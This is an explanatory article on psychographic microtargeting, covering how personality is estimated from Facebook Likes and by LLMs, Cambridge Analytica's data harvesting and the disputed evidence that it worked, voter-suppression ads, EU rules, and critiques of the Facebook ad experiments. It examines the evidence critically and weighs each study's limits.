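# Psychographic microtargeting, from Cambridge Analytica to AI-written persuasion

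## How personality-based targeting works

Microtargeting means using data about a person to choose which message they receive. For example, a campaign might mail parents about school funding and retirees about pensions. Psychographic microtargeting sorts people by psychological traits instead of the usual age, location or party. Two neighbors of the same age who vote the same way might see different advertisements because one is outgoing and the other is shy. Companies and political campaigns have both tried it. It became notorious in 2018 through Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data without their knowledge.

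Personality-based targeting assumes that a computer can estimate someone's personality from what they do online, and that people respond more to messages that suit their personality. Both could be true and targeting could still be a waste of money, if a good message sent to everyone worked just as well. That possibility matters more now that large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations, have made it cheap to estimate traits and write a separate message for each person.

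The traits are usually the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. Openness is a taste for new ideas and experiences; someone high in it orders the dish they have never heard of. Conscientious people like order and plans, and pack two days before a trip. Extraverts seek out company and excitement, and are the last to leave a party. Agreeable people try to get along with others, and give up the window seat to avoid a quarrel. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, anger and low moods, as in the person who lies awake over an email sent that afternoon. Some researchers reverse this scale and call it emotional stability. Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle.

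### Estimating the trait

Personality-based targeting starts with a person's digital footprint, the record they leave online, such as posts, purchases or Facebook Likes. Users click Like to show approval of a page, a band or a brand. A list of Likes doesn't include a personality score, so researchers need a group of people for whom they have both the footprint and the answers to a personality questionnaire.

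Much of the early work drew on users of myPersonality, a Facebook app owned by the Cambridge researcher David Stillwell. Users took a real personality test, saw their results immediately, and could donate their profile data to research. Andrews (2018), in *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica*, puts the resulting database at 3 million profiles.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used 58,466 of the American volunteers. They built a giant table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a person had liked the thing and a 0 everywhere else. Since almost every cell was a 0, they compressed the columns into 100 components, each of which is roughly a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. A linear regression then found the weights that best reproduced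 the questionnaire scores:

trait score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here each C is a person's value on one component and each β is the weight on it. To check the result, the researchers split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. The accuracy they reported is therefore for people whose answers were not used to set the weights.

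Denise, an invented example, has never taken a personality test. She has liked 60 things on Facebook, including Minecraft, Terry Pratchett and a fan fiction site, which are all on the study's list of Likes that best predict introversion. (Beer pong, cheerleading and dancing are among those that best predict extraversion.) The model turns her 60 Likes into values on the same 100 components, applies the weights, and returns an extraversion score well below average. Denise has not told anyone that she is shy, and she may not be, since plenty of sociable people play Minecraft.

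Researchers usually measure the accuracy of predicted personality scores by their correlation, written r, with questionnaire scores. An r of 1 means that the two line up perfectly, and an r of 0 means that the prediction is useless. Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the difference between people the prediction accounts for. For middling correlations, this share is much smaller than r itself. An r of .40, for example, explains 16% of the variance.

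Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations of .43 for openness, .40 for extraversion and .30 or less for the other three traits. They pointed out that the openness figure was close to the questionnaire's retest correlation of .50, which measures how well people's scores match when they take the test twice. The comparison is fair, but the figures are close partly because a 20-question test is a rough measure.

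Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), a study led by Wu Youyou of Cambridge, made headlines. It covered 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-question questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with people's own answers at .56, compared with .49 for the judgments of their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed 10 Likes to outperform a work colleague, 70 to outperform a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user at the time had about 227 Likes.

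These comparisons are easy to overinterpret because "more accurate" means closer to people's own answers on a questionnaire, and the researchers had fitted the model to those answers. The psychologist Ryne Sherman, who reviewed the paper before publication, made a related complaint in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?* (2018), a post on the blog of a company that sells personality tests. He argued that Likes are themselves a kind of self-report, so the study linked what people say they like to what they say they are like. He also pointed out that the study found friends' ratings and Likes captured largely different information, since each still predicted the questionnaire scores after the researchers allowed for the other.

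Sherman also converted the correlations into percentages. If you rate yourself above the median on a trait, your friends will guess so 74.5% of the time and the computer 78%, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are a little high. They match a common shortcut that adds half the correlation to 50%, but if scores follow a bell curve, the correct figures are about 66% and 69%.

Most correlations reported in later work have been below .56. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two reviews that pooled studies of digital footprints. In one, the correlations ranged from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. In the other, from 2020, the average was about .3.

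All of this needed thousands of people who had shared both their Likes and their test results. LLMs removed that requirement. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 status updates from each of 1,000 myPersonality users. In a few sentences of instructions, they asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait. The models had no training for the task, but their ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .29 on average, compared with .37 in earlier work for models trained specifically to read personality from Facebook posts. For 68 of the users, ratings from friends correlated with the users' own scores at about .30. Much of the models' accuracy came from the first 20 posts.

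Both models tended to rate people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than people rated themselves. On several traits, their errors were larger for men than for women, although they ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against women. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so .29 is a poor guide to what current LLMs can do. Still, the experiment showed that by 2023 anyone with access to a chatbot and someone's posts could get a personality estimate nearly as accurate as a purpose-built model's.

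| Prediction | r | Variance explained | Placed on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness from Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | .43 | 18% | 64% |
| Average trait from Likes, 2015 study | .56 | 31% | 69% |
| Average trait from friends' ratings, 2015 study | .49 | 24% | 66% |
| Average trait from posts, LLMs (Peters and Matz) | .29 | 8% | 59% |

The last column assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

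### Writing the message

Suppose a museum wants to sell an annual membership to Denise, who scores low on extraversion. It sends high scorers an ad promising Friday nights with a band, a bar and a crowd of 400, but it sends Denise an ad saying that the galleries are nearly empty on Tuesday mornings. The ad about empty galleries is a matched message for Denise, and the Friday night ad would be a mismatched one. An ad that offered a year of visits for the price of three, without mentioning crowds or quiet, would be generic.

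*Using Consumers' Digital Footprints for More Persuasive Mass Communication* (Matz and Kosinski, 2019) describes a real Facebook campaign for a British beauty retailer. The ad aimed at extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the one aimed at introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". The researchers picked the Likes whose fans had the highest and lowest average extraversion, such as parties at the high end and the television series *Stargate* at the low end. They then aimed each ad at people with the matching Likes, without scoring anyone individually. This is cruder than scoring Denise, but it requires no access to her data.

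Personality-based targeting used to be hard to scale because people had to write each version of an ad. A copywriter can produce a few versions, but hardly one for each customer. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review article, treats identifying what a person is like and customizing the message as a single challenge, and argues that generative AI addresses both parts. The same LLM can read a person's posts and write an ad for that person.

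The usual theory is that people hold opinions and do things for different reasons, and that a message is more persuasive when it addresses the reader's own reasons. Someone who might volunteer in order to meet people will respond to a pitch about meeting people, while someone with altruistic motives will respond to one about the good the work does. A matched message may hold attention better, and its arguments may carry more weight. A message that conflicts with what someone cares about can also put them off, which makes the matched message look effective by comparison even if it had little effect itself.

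*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) reviews the largest body of evidence on the theory, 702 experimental tests with about 206,000 participants. The correlation between which message people received and how they responded averaged r = .20 in favor of matched messages over comparison messages, so matching accounts for about 4% of the variation in responses. This is equivalent to a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the matched group ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group. That is a respectable effect for persuasion research, but it varies widely. By the reviewers' estimate, a new test could plausibly produce a correlation anywhere between −.38 and .66, with negative values meaning that matching backfired.

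The review covers much more than the Big Five, and its average probably overstates the effect of personality targeting. Many of the tests matched the message to a product, or to a mood or goal that the experimenters had just induced, and these found larger effects (.22) than tests that matched it to people's own characteristics (.17). When experimenters inferred the characteristic from something like nationality, the effect was .14. Inferring it from Likes is still a guess, though a different kind. The review also excludes the best-known Facebook advertising experiments, from 2017, partly because of signs that people had not been assigned to ads at random.

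### What a test measures, and against what

Experiments on matching differ in how they measure success. The easiest measure to collect is perceived persuasiveness, where researchers show Denise the ad and ask how persuasive she finds it. She might give the quiet Tuesday ad six out of seven and think no better of the museum. A more demanding test is to ask about her attitude to the museum afterwards, or whether she intends to join. The most demanding is to check whether she joined. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues excluded people's ratings of the message itself, so the .20 does not come from ads that people merely admired. Matching moved attitudes by .21, intentions by .19, self-reported behavior by .08, and behavior that researchers observed by .18. Matching probably doesn't affect observed behavior more than reported behavior. The two figures come from different studies, and the reviewers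 note that smoking trials, where behavior is hard to shift, weigh heavily in many of their smaller estimates.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Suppose the museum shows each of its three ads to 1,000 introverts and 1,000 extraverts, and counts the memberships sold. These numbers are invented:

| Ad | Sold to introverts | Sold to extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet Tuesdays | 50 | 30 |
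| Friday nights | 30 | 50 |
| A year for the price of three visits | 55 | 55 |

An experimenter who tested only the first two ads would correctly report that matching raised sales by two-thirds, from 30 to 50. But the museum would still do better by sending everyone the third ad, regardless of personality.

The real averages are kinder to matching than that. In the 702 tests, matched messages beat mismatched ones by .28 and generic ones by .17, so some advantage survives the harder comparison. I would not lean on the .17 too heavily, because

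 a generic message in an experiment need not be the best one that a campaign could write, and the figures for the different comparisons come from different studies. The reviewers raise the practical worry themselves: if most of the benefit lies in not sending people a message that grates on them, a single generic message could do about as well without the expense of finding out who is who.

Errors in the first step make it even harder for matched ads to beat a generic one. Suppose the museum's generic ad is weaker and sells only 45 memberships per 1,000 people. If the museum knew exactly who was introverted, matched ads would win by 50 to 45. But it has to infer this from Likes, and at a correlation of .3 it will put about 60% of people on the correct side of the median. The other 40% get the wrong ad, so sales come to 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42, and the generic ad wins again. The museum could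 reduce its errors by writing only to people with extreme scores, but it would then leave out most of its audience.

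## What Cambridge Analytica did and whether it worked

Cambridge Analytica was the American arm of SCL, a British group of companies that had sold influence campaigns around the world since the early 1990s. SCL set it up in December 2013 with money from Robert Mercer, a billionaire Republican donor. Alexander Nix, an SCL director, ran it. Steve Bannon, later the chief executive of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, was its vice president. The companies were formally separate, but Webb, Dowling and Farina (2021), in *Understanding Mass Influence*, found that SCL employed the staff, who worked across both.

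### Thirty million personality scores

In early 2014 SCL approached the Cambridge researchers who had shown that Facebook Likes predict personality. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university, gives the fullest account of these talks in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018). According to Kogan, David Stillwell refused to sell the myPersonality data because he had collected it for research. Stillwell and Michal Kosinski were willing to make predictions for SCL, but they wanted $500,000, which SCL thought was too much for an unproven product. Kogan took the job through a new company, Global Science Research (GSR).

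Kogan also had an app, and Facebook at the time let apps collect data about the friends of anyone who logged in. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this, but gave existing apps, including Kogan's, another year.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, described the data collection in its complaint in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). The FTC said a survey company recruited Americans in the summer of 2014 and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and log in to Facebook through the app. Half of them at first refused to share their Facebook data, so the app's makers added the promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app still collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads straight to their profile.

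The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 American app users and 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 friends per user. Facebook's better-known figure of 87 million is an upper estimate covering users and friends worldwide. SCL ended up with personality scores for about 30 million Americans. Most accounts call the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but Kogan says that this was a later quiz that only a few hundred people used, and that SCL never received its data.

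### The campaigns and the collapse

The firm's main American clients in the 2016 race were three Republican candidates. CNN (2018) reported that Ted Cruz's campaign paid it $5.8 million, Ben Carson's about $438,000 and Trump's just under $6 million. Trump's campaign, which hired the firm in the summer of 2016, paid $5 million of its total in a single payment that a former campaign official said was for television advertising. If so, about $1 million was left for everything else, including data work.

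Newspapers first reported on the Facebook data in December 2015. Facebook demanded that the firm delete it, and Nix signed a certificate of deletion in April 2017. The scandal broke in March 2018, when the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and Channel 4 published the account of Christopher Wylie, who had been research director until late 2014. Channel 4 also broadcast undercover footage in which Nix boasted that the firm could use bribes and entrapment to swing elections. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May.

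The penalties took longer. A British court fined SCL Elections, a sister company, £18,000 for defying an order to show David Carroll, an American professor, the data it held on him. Nix received a seven-year ban on running British companies. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain, and according to the law firm Seyfarth, the FTC fined it $5 billion in July 2019. The FTC also ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and, as MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* reported, anything developed from it. The fines were for mishandling data and disobeying regulators, so none required proof that any voter had changed their mind.

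### What the regulator found

The most detailed evidence about the data comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Its investigators reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to work backwards from them to what the firm had done. Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, reported the results to Parliament in a letter of 2 October 2020. As the ICO (2020) reconstructed it, the work had four steps:

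1. GSR fitted a model to the survey answers and Likes of the people it had paid, then used the model to score their friends, who had answered nothing.
2. GSR and SCL matched these scores to voter records by name, date of birth and location. The resulting file put predicted personality traits next to a person's address, age, voting history and likely party.
3. SCL used the 30 million matched records to predict partisanship and other attitudes, and applied those predictions to everyone in its database. Some of them concerned Likes for pages such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association".
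4. SCL looked for clusters of similar people to whom a campaign could advertise.

SCL could have held an extraversion score for someone in Ohio who had never heard of the app, if one of their friends had taken the survey.

The evidence runs out after the fourth step. The ICO couldn't determine whether any campaign had used GSR's data in a particular ad, although it suspected that some of the data was used in the 2016 presidential election. It also found signs that someone had applied similar models, which included predicted personality traits, to data from the Republican National Committee (RNC).

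SCL's methods were ordinary. Its analysts downloaded free software, tried several standard kinds of model and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO saw nothing proprietary in this. It thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and it found internal messages in which employees also doubted them.

The firm's marketing was grander. It advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO said may have been an exaggeration. The regulator listed some of what the firm held in September 2015:

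| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five, and each of them would have had about 4,130 data points. The list is incomplete, so the true total may have been higher. Only 10 of the 4,130 data points were psychological, and most of the rest were the kind any campaign could buy.

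The ICO found that the firm's only involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign was some early inquiries and a limited analysis of membership data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the EU. The data Kogan gave SCL could not have helped, because it covered American voters. Some of the suspicion arose because AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, placed ads for both SCL and Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign. But for Vote Leave it used the campaign's own data and Facebook's standard tool for finding similar users.

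Clarke (2020), in *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled*, observed that many people found all this underwhelming, and criticised journalists who had repeated the firm's sales talk as fact. But Clarke also read too much into the letter, writing that the ICO had found the firm unable to predict personality accurately, when the regulator had said only that accuracy was "likely much lower" for new people. The inquiry also had gaps. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) records that it demanded access to the firm's offices on 7 March 2018 and got in, with a warrant, on the evening of 23 March. Some of the devices it seized were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused interviews.

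### The dispute over its effect

The firm's executives were the most eager to say that it worked. In a 2016 talk about the Cruz campaign, Nix described selecting likely voters whose choice was uncertain and who were predicted to be "very low in neuroticism, quite low in openness, and slightly conscientious". The firm then narrowed the group to people who cared about gun rights and concluded that they needed a message on the issue suited to that personality. Kroll (2018) recounts Nix's boast that such methods had turned Cruz from an obscure senator into the only credible threat to Trump. Alex Tayler, the firm's chief data officer, told Channel 4's undercover reporter that Trump had won the Electoral College while losing the popular vote because of data and research.

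Wylie, who had turned against the firm, agreed that its methods were powerful. In *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Wylie (2018) said that the firm looked for emotional vulnerabilities such as paranoia and racial bias and aimed messages at them. He added that peer-reviewed research contradicted the claim that profiling doesn't work. But Wylie left before the presidential primaries and never worked directly on the firm's American campaigns. The research had shown that computers could estimate traits from Likes, and separate experiments published in 2017 had tested personality-matched ads for consumer products, but none of this is evidence that the firm changed votes.

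Kogan, who had supplied the scores, called them "highly inaccurate". By his estimate they were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. They beat random guessing, but did worse than simply assuming that everyone is average. This sounds damning, though a useful prediction can fail the same test. Suppose the predicted scores are as spread out as the real ones and correlate with them at r. Then:

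average squared error of the predictions = 2(1 − r) × variance of the trait

Assuming that everyone is average gives an error equal to the variance, and the predictions have a larger error than that whenever r is below .5. At an r of .3, their error is 1.4 times as large, yet they still put about 60% of people on the correct side of the median. Kogan's description could therefore apply to scores that were either weak or worthless. In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, given to the US Senate two months later, he went further and said there was "almost no chance" that the data could have helped a campaign. He was under public attack for supplying the data, which gave him a strong motive to play down its value.

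Campaign staff were scornful too. In late summer 2016, Trump's team compared the firm's model for finding likely supporters with one from the RNC, using the same raw data, and the RNC's was far more accurate. The Cruz campaign ran a similar test, and the firm lost that as well. A Carson aide said the phone book would probably have given a better return. These were failures to predict whom people support or to raise money, and they don't show whether a gun rights ad written for anxious people works better on them.

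By 2018 former Trump aides also had good reason to distance themselves from the firm, so an earlier denial is more useful. In December 2016, when the firm stood to gain from claiming credit, its head of product, Matt Oczkowski, told a forum hosted by Google that "we actually didn't really do any psychographics with the Trump campaign". Other executives had told the *New York Times* the same more than a year before the scandal, according to Fortune (2018). The main reason to doubt these denials is that there are signs of personality models in RNC data.

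The Trump campaign did microtarget. In CBS News' *Facebook "embeds," Russia and the Trump campaign's secret weapon*, the campaign's digital director, Brad Parscale, described running 50,000 to 60,000 versions of ads on an average day, many differing only in a color or a word. The ads were targeted by issue, so neighbors in Ohio might see ads about taxes, childcare or energy, depending on what they cared about. Asked about psychographics, Parscale said, "I just don't think it works."

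Political scientists had broader reasons for doubt. Hersh (2018), in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh*, pointed out that the voters Nix called "persuadable" were merely those whose choice the campaign couldn't predict, and unpredictability is a poor guide to whose mind an ad will change. Even models that predict whether a voter is Black or Hispanic are wrong 25–30% of the time, and personality is harder to predict. In experiments by Hersh and a colleague, voters penalized candidates for messages meant for another group, often enough to cancel the gains from correctly targeted messages.

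Persuasion is difficult even without these errors. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, added nine of their own, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. A later study of 34,000 people, which Clarke cites, found that political ads had small effects regardless of who sent or saw them. The zero average makes Tayler's claim much less likely, because the firm would have had to succeed where campaigns in general had failed, and with weak scores. It could still hide gains among some voters and losses among others.

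Cambridge Analytica could have tested whether matching ads to personality worked by sending matched ads to a random group of voters and a generic ad to the others, then surveying both groups. No such comparison has come to light. The ICO investigated how the firm handled data, not whether its ads persuaded anyone. The election result doesn't show whether the ads worked either. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, so even a tiny effect could have mattered there, but so could many other things that happened in 2016.

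### Ads meant to keep people from voting

Wylie also said that the firm offered "voter disengagement" as a service in the United States, which he understood to mean discouraging African Americans from voting. He had seen documents that mentioned the tactic but took no part in the projects. In October 2016 *Businessweek* quoted a senior Trump campaign official as saying that the campaign had "three major voter suppression operations under way", aimed at idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans. Parscale later told CBS News that the campaign had neither tried to suppress votes nor targeted people by race. In 2020 Channel 4 alleged that the campaign had used Facebook ads attacking Hillary Clinton to deter voters who were disproportionately Black. It pointed to lower Black turnout in some of the targeted areas, but turnout could have fallen there anyway because Barack Obama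 was no longer on the ballot.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on such ads, though not on Cambridge Analytica. About 13,500 Americans had installed a tool that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers identified 59,771 Facebook ads that urged people to boycott the election, misled them about voting, promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate favored by the targeted voters' own side. All came from groups, including Russia's Internet Research Agency, that had not reported their campaigning to the US authorities. The ads were targeted by race and place rather than personality, and non-White people in mostly non-White counties of battleground states received the most.

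The team then checked public records to see who had voted. They weighted the group that had not seen the ads so that it resembled the other group on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and past voting. Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen the ads and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The researchers equate this with 4.7 million votes nationally, but they appear to have applied the gap to every American adult, as though all of them had seen the ads.

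The ads may also not explain the whole gap, because nobody assigned them at random, and people who attract such ads may differ in ways that 35 characteristics miss. When Kim and colleagues split the comparison group in two, turnout among people who had seen the ads did not differ significantly from turnout among those who had seen only other political ads, or among those who had seen none. For non-White voters in mostly non-White battleground counties, the estimated drop was 17.3 points, which is very large for an ad campaign, but estimates for groups this small are imprecise. However, a check using turnout in 2012, before any of the ads ran, gave little sign of a spurious effect. The researchers urge caution about cause and effect. The ads may well have kept some people home, but they were not targeted using personality scores.

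### The rules that followed

Facebook had cut off apps' access to friends' data by May 2015, almost three years before the scandal broke. The broadest new law is the European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025. Political ads must now carry a label showing who paid for them and whether they were targeted. A campaign may use people's personal data to target them online only if they supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It therefore could not target people using data that an app had taken from their friends' accounts. The law also bans profiling that uses sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions.

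Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, responded by ending political ad sales in the EU shortly before the rules took effect, saying the requirements were too hard to apply. Campaigns there can no longer buy even a generic ad on Facebook, though a beauty retailer still can because the regulation doesn't cover ordinary product advertising.

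## Tests of targeted advertising written by people

Nobody is known to have tested Cambridge Analytica's ads against a fair comparison, but psychologists had tested personality-matched ads on Facebook users before the scandal broke. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported three campaigns for consumer products, which together reached about 3.7 million people, in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). They measured clicks, purchases and app installs rather than people's opinions of the ads. Their results are the best-known and most disputed evidence that psychographic microtargeting works.

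### Three Facebook campaigns

The researchers used Likes as a proxy for personality traits. For extraversion, they started with 65,536 Likes from the myPersonality database and kept those that had at least 400 fans and whose fans scored close to average on the other four traits. From the Likes that Facebook offered to advertisers, they then picked the eight with the most extraverted fans and the eight with the most introverted fans. They classified a user as an extravert or an introvert based on a single one of these Likes.

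This is a loose definition. People with the "extraverted" Likes averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, but people with the "introverted" Likes averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores within each group follow a bell curve, about 70% of the "extraverts" were more extraverted than average, and about 58% of the "introverts" were less extraverted than average. The researchers argue that their results are conservative, since a person's full history of Likes would classify them more accurately.

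Their largest campaign was the one for the British beauty retailer. It ran for seven days and targeted women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five ads for each personality type, and 38 women who judged the ads agreed that those meant for extraverts seemed more extraverted. The design was 2 × 2, meaning that each of the two audiences received both kinds of ad:

| Audience | Ads | People reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 people |
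|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverted (matched) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverted (mismatched) | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | Extraverted (matched) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverted (mismatched) | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |

Matched ads led to 238 purchases among about 1.58 million people, and mismatched ads to 152 among about 1.55 million. The purchase rate was 1.54 times as high with matched ads, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 50% more purchases. Matching produced only about 5 extra purchases per 100,000 people reached, but that could be worth having because showing an ad to one more person costs very little. The advertising cost per purchase was about £8.10 with matched ads and £12.70 with mismatched ones.

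About 0.33% of people clicked whether or not the ad was matched to them, so the whole effect came from what they did afterwards, on a website that was the same for everyone. A matched ad might make people readier to buy without making them more likely to click, but the pattern is odd.

Mismatched ads are also an easy baseline to beat. If the retailer had ignored personality and sent everyone the introverted ads, then going by the table it would have made 13.6 sales per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 for matching. That reduces the advantage of matching from 54% to 11%. Introverts would have seen the same ads either way, so the remaining gain comes entirely from extraverts, who bought at a rate of 14.4 per 100,000 with the extraverted ads and 11.4 with the introverted ones. If the ads were equally good, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The retailer couldn't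 have known in advance which ads were stronger, but it could have found out with a small trial that ignored personality.

The same problem is worse in the second campaign, which matched ads for a crossword app to people's openness. The campaign reached 84,176 Americans and led to 500 installs. People who saw a matched ad were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app. But the difference in installs came from people low in openness, 0.96% of whom installed the app after a matched ad, compared with 0.41% after a mismatched one. Among people high in openness, the rates were nearly the same, at 0.48% and 0.53%. The ad written for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad in both groups, so sending it to everyone would have worked at least as well as targeting.

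In the third campaign, the researchers advertised a bubble shooter game to American women aged 35 and over who were connected to similar games. This audience was somewhat introverted, averaging a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean for extraversion. The company's standard ad promised "intense action and brain-bending puzzles", while the tailored one suggested a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. Among 534,250 people, 0.37% installed the game after the tailored ad and 0.32% after the standard one. The campaign at least tested the tailored ad against one the company really used, but no extraverted audience saw the two ads, so the tailored one may simply have been better written. The researchers say further analyses suggest that better writing wasn't the whole explanation.

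### Who saw which ad

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study online experiments, objected in a 2018 letter to the journal that users had not been randomly assigned to the ads and that Facebook's software chooses who sees an ad. People who saw matched ads may therefore have differed from those who saw mismatched ones in ways unrelated to the message. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that this could threaten field studies in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their own results. Byron Sharp and two colleagues sent another critical letter that year, and Matz and colleagues answered it in *Psychological targeting produces robust effects*.

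The results of the beauty campaign give some support to the claim that matching ads to their audience increased sales. Each set of ads sold better to the audience it was written for. If Facebook had merely shown one set to keener shoppers, that set should have sold better to both audiences. The effect also remained after an adjustment for age. But Facebook could still have shown the two sets to different kinds of people within each audience, and age is only a small part of what it knows about its users.

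Researchers now call this problem divergent delivery. Each time a user is due to see an ad, the platform holds an auction. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid and on the platform's estimate of how likely the user is to respond to each ad. Two ads with the same budget and intended audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

This can make the worse ad look better. Suppose the museum's Friday night ad sells memberships to 50 in every 1,000 regular gallery-goers and 10 in every 1,000 other people, while its quiet Tuesday ad sells to 40 and 5. The Friday ad is better with both groups. But if the platform shows the Tuesday ad mostly to gallery-goers (80% of its audience) and the Friday ad mostly to everyone else (also 80%), the museum will see 33 sales per 1,000 from the Tuesday ad and 18 from the Friday ad. It will wrongly conclude that the Tuesday ad is better, with no warning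 in the platform's report.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, documented this process in recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. They used Facebook's testing tool, which randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see. The delivery software then chooses which eligible users see each ad. All 14 ads had the same intended audience, but women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. The audience for an unrelated ad about school attendance was 57% female. The researchers could detect these differences only because Facebook reports results by gender. They argue that even if the gender split had been the same for every ad, the audiences could have differed in ways that Facebook doesn't report. Adjusting for age, as Matz and colleagues did, can't rule this out.

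Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) made the first large-scale measurement in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Four of the five authors work for Meta at least part-time, and the fifth is Gordon, who co-wrote the 2018 letter. The team examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers compare two or more versions of a campaign. For each test, they checked whether the audiences were alike on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize what it knows about a user. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. They also checked 3,204 "Lift" tests, in which Meta withholds an ad from a random group of the people who would otherwise have seen it. In those tests, only 0.16% of the differences were that large.

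Many of the A/B tests compared campaigns that were meant to reach different people, which inflates the 22%. Burtch and colleagues separately analyzed 46,912 tests in which the campaigns shared the same goal, audience, budget and bidding. Among those aimed at getting people to act, for example by buying something, 14.4% of the differences were still above the threshold. Among those aimed only at making people aware of a product, the figure was about 5%, because the software then does less to target likely buyers. When the ads were also single still images that each user saw about once, the imbalance nearly disappeared, but only 20 tests met those conditions. Even then, the researchers advise against treating an A/B test as definitive.

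The 1.54 therefore can't be attributed to the wording and pictures alone, though this doesn't prove that divergent delivery produced the 2017 results. The distinction may not matter to a retailer that wants to know what will sell on Facebook, delivery software included. Braun and Schwartz, in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, tell advertisers with that aim to keep using A/B tests. But divergent delivery is also an alternative to psychographic targeting, because a platform that learns who responds to each ad already does some of the matching without personality scores.

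### Political messages

Political campaigns can avoid the delivery problem by testing messages in a survey, where the researcher decides who sees which message. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested video ads this way, about the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and about a universal basic income. MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, describes two stages. More than 23,000 people first watched one randomly chosen ad each, or only read basic information about the policy, and then gave their views. The researchers trained a model on these answers to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person.

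They then recruited over 5,000 new people. Some saw the ad that had done best overall, some saw one picked at random, and some saw the ad the model chose for them. The targeted ad therefore had to outperform the best single ad available.

Choosing the ad by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. If the best single ad raised support for a policy by 2 points, for example, targeting would raise it by up to 3.4. But using as many as four characteristics, such as age, ideology and moral values, added nothing further, probably because the characteristics overlap. A campaign that knows someone is a Republican can already guess a lot about their ideology and values. Each extra characteristic also divides the test audience into smaller groups, which leaves less evidence about which ad suits each group.

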